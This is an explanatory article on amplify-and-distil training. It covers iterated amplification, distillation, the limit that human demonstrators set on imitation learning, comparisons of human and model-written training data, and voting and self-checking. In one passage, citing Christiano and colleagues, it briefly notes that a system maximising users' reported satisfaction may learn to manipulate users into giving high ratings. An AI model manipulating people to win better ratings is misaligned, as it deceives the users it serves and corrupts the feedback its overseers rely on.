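# Using amplified AI to produce training data better than human demonstrations

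## Training on demonstrations and the amplify-and-distil loop

Amplify-and-distil training is a family of methods for improving a machine-learning model using its own work. Developers first get better answers from the model than it would give in a single quick attempt, by giving it more time, running several copies, adding human help or checking the results with other software. They then train the model to produce those better answers directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a version of this, called iterated amplification, in writings beginning in 2016, and developers of language models now routinely use related procedures. The methods address a limit of learning by imitation, which is that for some tasks no one has done work good enough to copy.

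### Copying answers and scoring answers

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large and varied body of text. This makes it good at continuing documents, which is not quite the same as answering a question or carrying out a task.

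Supervised fine-tuning closes much of the distance. It is more next-token training, but on a smaller set of demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded example of a task, done from start to finish: a mathematics problem with its worked solution, say, or the log of a programmer finding and repairing a fault. Write x for the question and y₁, y₂, … y_T for the tokens of the demonstrated answer. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

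L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token when it has the question and the earlier part of the answer before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. This is the standard recipe. The developers of a model for English and Korean used it in both of the fine-tuning stages that the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes, on data that combined manually annotated material, such as competition mathematics, with reasoning that other models had written.

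The formula has no term for whether the answer is right, so a mistaken demonstration counts as much as a correct one. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for each token matches how often the demonstrators would have written it.

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of demonstrations. The model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training raises the average score by making the kinds of answer that scored well more probable. A checker is any program, person or other model that accepts, rejects or ranks answers. Because the model learns from its own answers, it can in principle arrive at ones that no demonstrator ever wrote. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on demonstrations requires written-out reasoning from human annotators, a leading model or known solutions, whereas reinforcement learning can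 work with only a score on the final result. In that study, a small model trained on rule-generated problems improved steadily on benchmarks of real questions.

Most developers use both. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of models, describes a pipeline that starts with fine-tuning on synthetic examples of long reasoning, then trains on preferences between pairs of answers, and ends with reinforcement learning.

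Either way, the demonstrations or scores have to come from somewhere. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call both of them training signals and sort them by source. For some tasks a program can supply the signal, for example by calculating the result of a game. For others a person can, by labelling images or judging how well a car drives. Other tasks, such as designing a city's transit system or setting economic policy, are "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can perform or judge them well. For these, developers tend to substitute something they can measure. One example in the paper is users' reported satisfaction, which usually goes along with benefit to society, but a system that maximises it hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

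### The loop

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) defines it as a probability distribution over the actions available in a given state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the actions are the possible next tokens, so the model is a policy.

Amplification is any procedure that gets better answers from a model by using more resources on each one. A very simple example is to ask the model the same question four times and keep an answer that passes a check. The amplified system is the model plus whatever amplification adds, which here is the three extra attempts and the check. Like the model, it maps questions to answers, so it is also a policy, but it is slow and resource-intensive.

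Distillation means training a model to directly give the answers that a slower or more compute-intensive system produced. Engineers often use the word for making a smaller model. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), for example, reports that Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, which runs on consumer hardware, from the much larger Muse Spark. In the amplify-and-distil loop, the model learns from its own amplified version and need not get any smaller.

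The loop then has four steps:

1. Start from a model, M.
2. Run the amplified system, built around M, on a set of questions.
3. Keep its answers, or those of them that pass some filter, as new demonstrations.
4. Train M on these demonstrations, and return to the beginning with the resulting model as the new M.

One pass through amplification and distillation is a round.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for agents that act in the physical world, describes a full round of this kind. The developers had already used reinforcement learning to bring out longer reasoning in the model. They took a large pool of questions with bare answers, had the model write four candidate lines of reasoning for each, and filtered the candidates down to about one million examples. They then trained an earlier copy of the model, from before the reinforcement learning, on these examples. The result became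 the starting point for a second stage of reinforcement learning.

A model can also be amplified by doing more computation on each token instead of making more attempts. *LoOPSD* (2026) does this by applying a stretch of the network's internal layers more than once. The method searches for a stretch whose repetition helps, distils the result into the ordinary network, and then searches again from the distilled network. It stops when it finds no useful repetition in validation, or after a preset number of rounds.

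### Two conditions for progress

As that stopping rule suggests, the loop works only if the amplified system beats M and training keeps part of the gain. Anthony and his co-authors describe both conditions in terms of an expert (their amplified system) and an apprentice (the network that learns from it). The gap between the apprentice and the improved expert limits how much the next apprentice can improve in that round, and the quality of the imitation determines how close it comes to that limit.

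In symbols, let q(M) be the model's average score on some set of questions, q(A) the amplified system's score on the same set, and k the share of the difference that survives training. The new model M′ then scores

q(M′) = q(M) + k · [q(A) − q(M)]

Suppose that M gets 40% of the questions right, the amplified system gets 60%, and training keeps three quarters of the gain (k = 0.75). The new model scores 55%. If the amplified system built on this new model reaches only 65%, the same k gives 62.5% after the next round. The second gain is smaller because amplification added less. Once amplification adds nothing, the model stops improving, however faithful the training. If training keeps none of the gain, each round starts from the same place as the last. A model trained repeatedly on model output may also lose quality and variety, which researchers call model collapse.

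An amplified system used to produce training data hardly needs to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues observe that if ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, their answers are still worth learning from. Using ten times the compute for every answer would be hard to justify in a product, but here the extra compute is needed only to produce the demonstrations. After training on them, a single copy gives answers closer to the team's.

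The main possible sources of the extra quality are more reasoning on each question, more copies of the model, AI-assisted human judgement, and checks from outside the model. A system may combine several of them.

### Better than M, than the demonstrators, than anyone

A successful round yields a model better than M. This does not necessarily make it better than the typical demonstrator whose work it first copied, or better than the best human with ample time.

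A hypothetical example shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose M solves 40% of a set of hard problems, the annotators who wrote its demonstrations solve 55% with 15 minutes per problem, and the best specialist in the field solves 90% given a month. A loop that brings the model to 50% has improved only on M. At 60%, the model has also overtaken the typical demonstrator, which may be very valuable commercially, but it is still 30 points behind the specialist. Anyone who reports that a model has "surpassed human demonstrations" should therefore specify which humans and how long they had.

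A model can be "better than M" in more than one sense. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) distinguishes a model that more readily produces answers its starting version could already reach, given enough tries, from a model that goes beyond that range. It gives both models K attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The problems are in a small artificial language for transforming text, and an exact interpreter checks every answer. Self-training helped, and the level the model could reach rose over the rounds, but with a large enough K the starting model overtook the trained one in every training run. The loop had made good answers more likely to come up early without adding to what the model could find. The paper uses "amplification" only for this weaker result, a narrower sense than Christiano's. The finding comes from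 one artificial domain and may not hold elsewhere, but it does mean that a higher score on the first attempt is not by itself evidence of a new ability.

The early theory concerned the largest of the three claims. Christiano and his co-authors write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human expert, which is much more than the same expert with a free month. Their experiments did not test this. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the work, states that the goal on its five toy problems was to match ordinary supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it. The claim is also hard to test on tasks beyond human scale, since by definition no person can perform them well or readily judge whether they have been done well.

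### From the essays of 2016 to current practice

Christiano started from the difficulty of writing down what a powerful AI system ought to do. In an October 2016 essay, he suggested defining a transformation that turns any policy into a better one, rather than defining "good" itself. His example was a question-answering program that cannot say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves more readily in water. A person can still find the answer with the program's help, by asking it how to measure solubility and how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre of water. From the replies (360 grams and 2 kilograms), the person can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble.

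The following year Anthony and his co-authors published expert iteration, in which a search through possible moves serves as the amplified system and a neural network learns from it. They tested it on the board game Hex. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) took DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which works in much the same way, as a proof of concept for his own proposal. The network learns to skip the computationally intensive search, but the search gets stronger as the network improves, so the network "chases this moving target", as Christiano puts it.

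"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) gave iterated amplification its technical form. A human expert H receives a question, puts subquestions to several copies of the current model X, and combines their replies into an answer. X then learns from the answers that H and the copies produce together. At first X answers at random, so it in effect learns from H alone. As X becomes useful, H's role shifts towards coordinating the copies. Unlike expert iteration in games, where the rules determine who won, iterated amplification has no outside measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how H divides the questions and weighs the replies.

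Developers later adopted mostly the mechanics of the loop, replacing the coordinating human with automatic filters. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard practice for training software agents, which is to discard failed runs and train on the rest. In programming tasks, a run fails if its repair does not pass the tests. In the paper's trials, discarding the failures raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4%.

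Newer pipelines also combine copying with scoring. In on-policy distillation, the learning model writes its own text and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for every token, so the learner gets corrections on the mistakes it actually makes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced a whole stage of reinforcement learning with this method.

Much of this model-written data, however, comes from a different, stronger model. For the fine-tuning stage of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, the developers generated data mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and for part of the training they did not filter it for correctness. Meta's team did filter its data, keeping only Muse Spark runs that scored above a threshold and giving priority to runs from later in Muse Spark's training. Both are distillation, but neither shows a model learning from its own amplified answers. *Teacher-Free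 Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* argues that when a stronger teacher is involved, any apparent novelty is capped at the teacher's level, and that one cannot tell whether the loop itself produced the gain.

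## How far imitation of people can go

Fine-tuning rewards a model for matching its demonstrators, including their mistakes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, states the usual conclusion: "Imitate them perfectly and you match them. You do not pass them." This is nearly true of a model that copies one careful person. But most models learn from many people, and a crowd can sometimes give better answers than any of its members.

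### The demonstrator ceiling

The demonstrator ceiling is the limit that the quality of the demonstrators sets on a model trained only to copy them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give it a precise form. Suppose there are k demonstrators, and write fᵢ(y | x) for the probability that demonstrator i answers question x with y. Each training example pairs a question with the answer of one demonstrator, picked at random. The answers to x in the training data then follow the average of the k distributions:

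f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)]

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces f̄ exactly.

Now give every answer a score, called its reward, and let R(f) be the average reward of someone whose answers follow f. Because R weights each reward by the probability of the answer, the reward of a mixture is the same mixture of the separate rewards:

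R(f̄) = (1/k) · [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ the largest of R(f₁), …, R(f_k)

The equation implies that a perfect imitator gets exactly the average score of its demonstrators. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the imitator scores no higher than the best demonstrator, which is the paper's Proposition 1. It scores lower than the best demonstrator unless all of them are equally good.

Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model's average reward is higher than every demonstrator's. Their Proposition 1 rules this out if the model samples from the learned distribution without altering it, every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given question, and the training data covers the test questions. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice, and each failure gives the model a possible way to outperform its best demonstrator.

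### Low temperature as a vote

Developers often alter the distribution, usually with a setting called temperature (τ), which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At τ = 1 these stay the same. At τ = 0.1 the first answer gets more than 99% of the probability. As τ approaches zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer.

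For a model that has learned the average of its demonstrators, the most probable answer is the one that they collectively favour. Low temperature therefore works like a vote among the people in the training data. (Researchers also take votes among many samples from one model, which is a form of amplification.)

Consider three demonstrators who answer the same three questions, each getting a different one wrong:

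| | Demonstrator A | Demonstrator B | Demonstrator C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | wrong | right | right | right |
| Question 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| Question 3 | right | right | wrong | right |
| Score | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

A perfect imitator assigns probability 2/3 to the right answer on every question. At τ = 1 it scores 2/3 on average, as Proposition 1 requires, while near τ = 0 it answers every question correctly.

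If all three people had instead failed on question 3, its right answer would never have appeared in the training data, and the model would score 2/3 at any temperature. A majority vote can also score lower than one of the voters. If A gets all three questions right but B and C share a misconception about question 3, the majority scores 2/3 and A scores 3/3.

The remaining propositions generalise the example. By Proposition 2, sampling at a low enough temperature beats every demonstrator if and only if always choosing the most probable answer does. Proposition 3 covers a single demonstrator who knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random. Suppose there are four options and the person picks at random 40% of the time. The right answer then comes up 70% of the time (60% on purpose and 10% by luck) and each wrong answer 10%. A model trained on enough of this person's answers can score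 100% at low temperature, so even one demonstrator can be enough if the mistakes are random.

Proposition 4 concerns people who each know one subject perfectly and guess in the others. With two such people and four options per question, the right answer has a probability of 62.5% in either person's subject (the average of 100% and 25%), and each wrong answer has 12.5%. The low-temperature model is right in both subjects, although neither person is. In all these cases, the right answer is the most probable because the errors are spread over several wrong answers.

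### Models trained on weak chess players

To see whether this happens with real people, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next move in human chess games. The games came from Lichess, a free online chess server whose archive for January to October 2023 holds about a billion games. The training data contained only lists of moves and results, with no pictures of the board, no rules and no information about who was playing well.

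The researchers limited the demonstrators' skill by keeping only games between players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. A rating estimates a player's strength from past results. Each trained model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At higher temperatures, they lost their advantage over the players they were trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

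Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a few positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move the 1000-rated model might make. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimate from 37.8% to about 40%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits a familiar picture of weak players, who may play reasonably until they blunder badly. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder is rare in the combined data, and low temperature removes it.

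Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its training data were less diverse. They measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and the variation fell with each increase in the cutoff. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that this doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000, because the stronger players' remaining weaknesses are more likely to be things they all fail to see. The evidence is limited, since it comes from three datasets and positions from the middle of a game hardly ever recur often enough to measure. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that a model this small, playing without seeing the board, cannot get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from.

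The paper cautions that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find new solutions that a human expert could not devise. The 1000-rated model plays like a 1000-rated player who blunders less. The programs that overtook human champions did so by search and by playing against themselves.

### Combining what different people know

People who are wrong about a subject are often wrong in the same way, so their errors do not always cancel out when a model imitates many of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. In denoising, the model averages away errors that demonstrators do not share. In selection, it follows whichever demonstrators know the subject. In generalisation, it combines knowledge that no single demonstrator had in full.

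The researchers tested each mechanism on many invented facts about fictional people, places and other entities, so that the facts could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data. Simulated writers, each with some true and some false beliefs, produced paragraphs of simple sentences. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on these paragraphs and then had it complete facts.

To test denoising, the researchers replaced a fixed share of each writer's beliefs with random errors of a plausible type, such as one country for another. When each writer had only 20% of the facts right, a model trained on 100 writers still answered over 80% of the questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' own. The right answer did not need a majority, because on a typical fact about 20 writers agreed on the truth while the other 80 were spread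 over many different errors.

Selection works when demonstrators write more about the topics they know. It doesn't require the ignorant majority to agree, or even a low sampling temperature. For example, if a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 100% of the time in their own field and 20% in the other's, each scores 60% on a test that covers both fields equally. If each writes 90% of the material in their own field, a perfect imitator gives the right answer with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92%. If both write equally about everything, the imitator also scores 60%.

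Abreu and colleagues state a condition that two demonstrators, a and b, must meet if a model is to beat both of them in this way:

average over x of [rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)] · [g(a | x) − g(b | x)] > 0

Here rₓ(a) is the reward that a earns on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that a is the one who wrote about x. The condition requires that people tend to write more about the questions they answer better. In the experiment, each simulated writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough writers, and a strong enough tendency to stick to familiar topics, the model reached almost perfect accuracy. It is less clear how well ordinary text meets the condition. Lawyers presumably write more about law than cryptographers do, but so do many people with strong opinions and no legal training.

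Generalisation proved much harder. The test questions required combining two facts, such as who wrote a certain book and where that author was born, when one writer knew the first fact and a different writer knew the second. The model had learned nearly all of the single facts and had seen 80,000 two-step examples in which one writer knew both parts. It scored 34% on the test questions, against 20% for a simple shortcut based on which entities tend to appear together. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate entity before answering raised it to more than 60%, but, as the paper notes, this turns the task into two separate questions, each of which a single writer could have answered.

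Of the three mechanisms, generalisation comes closest to producing something that nobody demonstrated, and it gave the weakest results. Even there, somebody already knew every ingredient. The paper notes that its scheme leaves out "skill discovery", where a model acquires an ability absent from the data.

### Human and model demonstrations compared

Averaging concerns mistakes in what people write. But several direct comparisons with model-written demonstrations have found that human demonstrations can be poor training material even when they are entirely correct.

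The most striking study is *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked volunteers with experience of competitive mathematics to solve 50 problems and record their thinking in great detail. They also took one correct solution to each problem from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The human and model solutions were of roughly similar length. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, on each set and tested them on 256 competition problems.

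| Training examples | Correct on a single attempt | Correct by majority of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model (better of two edits on single attempts) | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Solutions from the reasoning model | 19.3% | 33.6% |

Between the first version and the fourth, the volunteers restructured their solutions to resemble open-ended exploration, adding marked changes of direction and attempts at simpler special cases. None of the later versions beat the first. Qwen2.5-32B solved 5.4% with only worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, so training on the human solutions gained practically nothing.

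Du and colleagues think the difference may lie in when people write. Someone who writes after solving a problem tends to reconstruct the reasoning and state conclusions before the steps that led to them. The reasoning model's text records the search as it happens, including partial results. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The researchers remain optimistic that carefully prepared human examples could work.

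Another possible explanation is that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared verified human solutions with two sets written by a stronger model, one with only correct final answers and one with only wrong ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small model Gemma-2-2B scored at best 17% after training on the human solutions and 23% after training on model-written ones. Even training on the solutions with wrong final answers gave better results than training on the human ones.

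Two observations support the resemblance explanation. The learning model had a lower loss on the model-written solutions from the start, so it already assigned such text a higher probability. When Chandra and colleagues had a model paraphrase the human solutions, training on the paraphrases worked better than training on the originals, although the mathematics was the same. They also argue that a solution with a wrong final answer usually contains many valid steps.

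Correctness still matters. On Countdown, a harder puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, the three models trained on correct solutions scored 34% to 38%, while those trained on incorrect solutions scored 16% to 21%.

The advantage of model-written text also varies by task. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), a Mistral model scored 44.0% on grade-school mathematics problems after training on the dataset's own solutions, and 62.5% after training on GPT-4's answers. On basic programming problems, it scored 37.0% after training on the dataset's solutions, 34.7% after training on GPT-4's and 40.3% after training on Claude's.

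These comparisons show that human text can be a poor format for teaching a model, even when the people know the answers. Because they involve distillation from a stronger teacher, they provide much less evidence about whether models can train themselves to surpass people.

### Skill, time, inconsistency and cost

The ceiling on human demonstrations therefore has several causes, and they call for different remedies.

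Inconsistency is the most tractable problem with human demonstrations. People make slips, and some annotators are better than others. Ordinary fine-tuning treats all demonstrations alike, which lowers the quality of the resulting policy when some of them are poor, as *REALM* (2026) notes. *REALM* instead records who wrote each example and estimates each person's expertise during training, so nobody has to grade the annotators beforehand. It models every answer as a blend of the best answer and a random guess, with more weight on the guess for weaker annotators. This assumption is close to the one behind Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 3 and has a similar weakness, since a misconception that many annotators share does not look like a random guess.

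Mistakes are harder to remove from demonstrations of long tasks. If a demonstrator makes a mistake on 1% of steps, about 37% of their 100-step demonstrations will be free of mistakes, but only about one in 23,000 of their 1,000-step demonstrations will be. A model therefore has very few examples of what to do late in a long task that has gone well so far. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a worst-case result of this kind in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. To match the demonstrator's error-free performance from recordings alone, a learner may need exponentially more recordings as the task gets longer, even if it knows how often the errors occur and what they look like.

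The exponential growth disappears if the learner can attempt the task itself and ask the demonstrator at every step what they would do next. In experiments with arithmetic and word problems, Sriraman and colleagues found that this worked much better than copying recordings when the teacher was noisy. Their teachers were programs and models, which can keep answering such questions. With human teachers, the same method would avoid the problem of inconsistency but would be expensive, because a person would have to answer at every step.

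*Quiet-STaR* (2024) describes hand-written reasoning as expensive and difficult to scale. Models may reduce the expense, but so far the evidence from robotics is mixed. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), Kim, Trevithick and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control a robot arm directly and recorded its successes. They combined 20 of these recordings with 20 human demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as stacking cups and folding a cloth, and trained a small, fast policy on the mixture. It succeeded in 41 of 80 trials, the same as a policy trained on 40 human demonstrations per task.

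The paper cautions that this does not establish that the two sources are equivalent. It does not test a policy trained on the 20 human demonstrations alone, so the extra 20 might have contributed little. Some of the model's recordings also took more than 100 minutes each. For cup stacking, the computing cost of a successful recording fell from about $18 to $7 as the model had more earlier successes to refer to, not counting failed attempts.

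Time also limits demonstrations, since a recording shows only what the demonstrator managed in the time allowed. But more time can improve the answer without making the demonstration more useful. In the study by Du and colleagues, volunteers kept revising their solutions, and the model trained on those solutions did not improve.

Imitation is still limited by the demonstrators' skill. If none of them can do a task, there is no correct majority or specialist to imitate. *Quiet-STaR* makes this point about reasoning, where annotation offers no clear path to problems harder than the annotators can solve.

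In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) studied the same problem in robots that people operate remotely with virtual-reality equipment. The operators attempted three tasks ten times each: moving a plate of round tomatoes without spilling any, passing a marker from one gripper to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass. They succeeded once at the marker task and never at the other two.

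The operators could nevertheless see what was going wrong. For example, the plate tilted when one arm rose higher than the other. Song and colleagues had a coding agent, a language model that writes and revises programs, write rules to prevent likely failures of this kind. The rules adjusted the operator's commands before they reached the robot. After each batch of attempts, the agent examined the recordings and revised the rules. In one batch of the marker task, the gripper stood the marker upright but knocked it over on release in nine out of ten attempts, so the agent added a slow, controlled release. With the best version of the rules, operators succeeded in 70%, 90% and 90% of attempts, compared with 20%, 60% and 60% using rules written by human experts.

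The researchers then trained a policy on the new recordings, including some failures, and kept the rules active while it ran. It succeeded in 70%, 60% and 60% of trials, compared with 0%, 40% and 40% for the same policy without the rules. Each rate is rough because it comes from only ten trials. The earlier rates of 70%, 90% and 90% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best version of the rules by its score on those same attempts.

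The tasks are less impressive than the title suggests, since most people can carry a plate of tomatoes with their own hands, but unaided operators could not demonstrate it through the robot. The experiment does show that helping operators can produce demonstrations they could not provide alone. Although assistance improved the demonstrations, the trained policy did not outperform the assisted operators in any of the three tasks.

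## Longer reasoning, repeated sampling and self-checking

A model can often improve on its first quick answer without human help or an answer key, just by doing more computation on the question. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call this test-time scaling. It improves the answer at hand but typically leaves the model unchanged, so a developer who wants a lasting gain has to record the better answers and train on them. Four common procedures use the extra computation in different ways:

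| Procedure | What the model does | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning | Writes out intermediate steps before answering | One answer with its reasoning | Grows with the length of the text |
| Majority voting | Answers the question n times | The most common answer | n answers |
| Best-of-n | Answers n times and judges each answer v times | The answer with the best judgements | n answers and n × v judgements |
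| Critique and revision | Answers once, then criticises and rewrites the answer up to r times | The first version that passes, or the last one | 1 answer, up to r critiques and r revisions |

A model can generate the n answers in a vote at the same time. Revisions take longer, because each one can start only after the critique before it is finished.

### Reasoning at greater length

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If it must answer 47 × 86 without writing any working, it has to work out the first digit in a single pass through the network. If it first writes 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, it only has to add them. The written steps act as working memory, and more steps mean more computation. When Abreu and colleagues had a model combine two facts, writing out the intermediate entity linking them helped in the same way.

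Longer reasoning can require generating a lot of text. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, allowed their models up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The extra text can also be wasted. Earlier studies that they review found models writing needlessly long reasoning on easy problems and, in other cases, abandoning promising lines of thought too soon.

Reasoning helps when the answer follows from information the model already has, but it does much less for plain recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families for past closing values of a stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. Raising the models' reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often they produced the right value. A model that fails to recall a basketball score cannot derive it from other facts.

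### Voting among repeated answers

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and the model gets it right with probability p each time. Ask it three times, independently, and take the majority. The majority is right if all three answers are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

When a question has two possible answers, a majority vote over three independent samples raises an accuracy of 0.6 to 0.648 but lowers an accuracy of 0.4 to 0.352. Voting reinforces the answer the model gives most often, so it reduces accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. Repeating the vote over many rounds of training would widen the gap between the two accuracies.

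Voting may not help even a model that is right more than half the time on average. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on half of a test and a 30% chance on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote over three samples raises accuracy on the easy half to 97.2% but lowers it on the hard half to 21.6%, so the average falls to 59.4%.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) directly compares one verdict with a majority of three. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model judged whether solutions to 60 problems were correct, and their verdicts were compared with those of a stronger model that could see the right answers. Across 16 combinations of model, problem set and prompt, voting never changed the accuracy by more than 1.7 percentage points, which is one problem out of 60. In one case, a single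 verdict and the majority were both right 60.0% of the time, whereas the formula predicts 64.8% for the majority.

The likely reason is that the model gave nearly the same verdict each time it saw the same solution. On any one solution, p is then close to 0 or 1, and at those values f(p) is almost equal to p. The 60% is an average over solutions that the model reliably judges correctly and others that it reliably misjudges.

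Bringing in a different model may help less than hoped. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered more than 90% of the questions on the stock-index data correctly, but both got the same questions wrong more than twice as often as expected by chance.

Voting works better on questions with many possible answers. As with votes across human demonstrators, the right answer can win without a majority if the errors are spread over many wrong answers. In the competition mathematics test by Du and colleagues, every trained model did better by majority vote than on single attempts.

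A vote can also select training data. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration of the loop on language models. The model wrote several reasoned answers to each of many questions, without using known solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to the most common answer. If the original model is seen as an imitation of a person writing, this is close to Christiano's proposal, because the imitated person thinks for longer and a new model learns the conclusions. But when the most common answer is wrong, the vote still selects it and training reinforces it.

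### Best-of-n and the generation-verification gap

Best-of-n uses a checker instead of a vote. The model writes n answers, the checker rates them, and the procedure returns the highest-rated one. With a perfect checker, it succeeds whenever at least one answer is right. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. A model that is right 20% of the time would then succeed on 83% of questions with eight attempts.

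A model that acts as its own checker is far from perfect. Suppose it accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. Among the answers it accepts, the share that is right is

p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·b]

If a equals b, this share is just p, and the checking has achieved nothing. *Mind the Gap* (Yuda Song and colleagues, 2024) formalised the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's answers improve when the model filters them by its own judgement. For a checker that only accepts or rejects, the gap is the share above minus p.

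Qi and colleagues measured a and b on knights-and-knaves puzzles. Each puzzle describes a group of people, each of whom always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must use their statements to work out who is which. They showed each model 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, asked it to judge each one repeatedly, and accepted a solution if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable. The model with 4 billion parameters (4B) accepted 26 right solutions and 21 wrong ones, so 55% of the solutions it accepted were right. The 1B model accepted 16 right solutions and 15 wrong ones, so 52% were right. Half of the original solutions were right, so self-checking raised the share of right solutions by about five percentage points for the larger model and two for the smaller.

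A stricter filter can make the accepted set more accurate. Suppose p = 0.4, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. A single judgement leaves a set that is 55% right. If the filter requires five favourable judgements out of five, and the judgements are independent, a falls to 0.59 and b to 0.03, and the accepted set is 93% right. Only about a quarter of the candidates pass, including fewer than 60% of the right ones, so the model has to write more of them. If the checker misjudges the same answers every time, as the voting results suggest it often does, the extra judgements help much less.

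### Recognising facts without recalling them

Davidson and colleagues describe three kinds of reasons why checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Some computational problems, such as many puzzles, take much less work to check than to solve. In matters of taste, people can recognise great prose that they could never write. With facts, recognising a name is easier than recalling it.

Their study concerns facts, and it compares how accurately a model judges answers with how accurately it produces them. This is a looser notion of the gap than the gain from filtering, and it needs a correction for guessing. A coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the right name. If a share α of the proposed answers is wrong, they score the model's judgement as

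(1 − α) · P(accepts a right answer) + α · P(rejects a wrong answer) − max(α, 1 − α)

The last term is the accuracy of a checker that always gives the more common verdict. For example, when 10% of the proposals are wrong, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time and scores zero.

To see where the gap comes from, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They trained eight open models from four families on the paraphrases alone. In every family, the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed quickly, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off. A model may therefore have partly learned many facts that it can confirm but not state, and self-checking can use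 this knowledge.

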